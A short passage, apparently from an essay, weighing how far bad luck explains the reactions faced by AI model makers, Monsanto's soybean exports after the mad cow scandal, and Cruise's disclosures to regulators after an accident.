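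By this test, the June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos is the best candidate for an unpredictable reaction. Critics had warned that the models were dangerous, but none seems to have predicted an export order. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic is a weaker candidate, because Pete Hegseth had threatened to make it.

Bad luck explains less of the other two cases that involved an unexpected event. Monsanto could not have foreseen the mad cow scandal when it developed its soybeans, but the first cargoes arrived eight months after the scandal broke, which left time to separate or label the beans. Cruise could not have foreseen the accident, but it chose what to tell regulators afterward.
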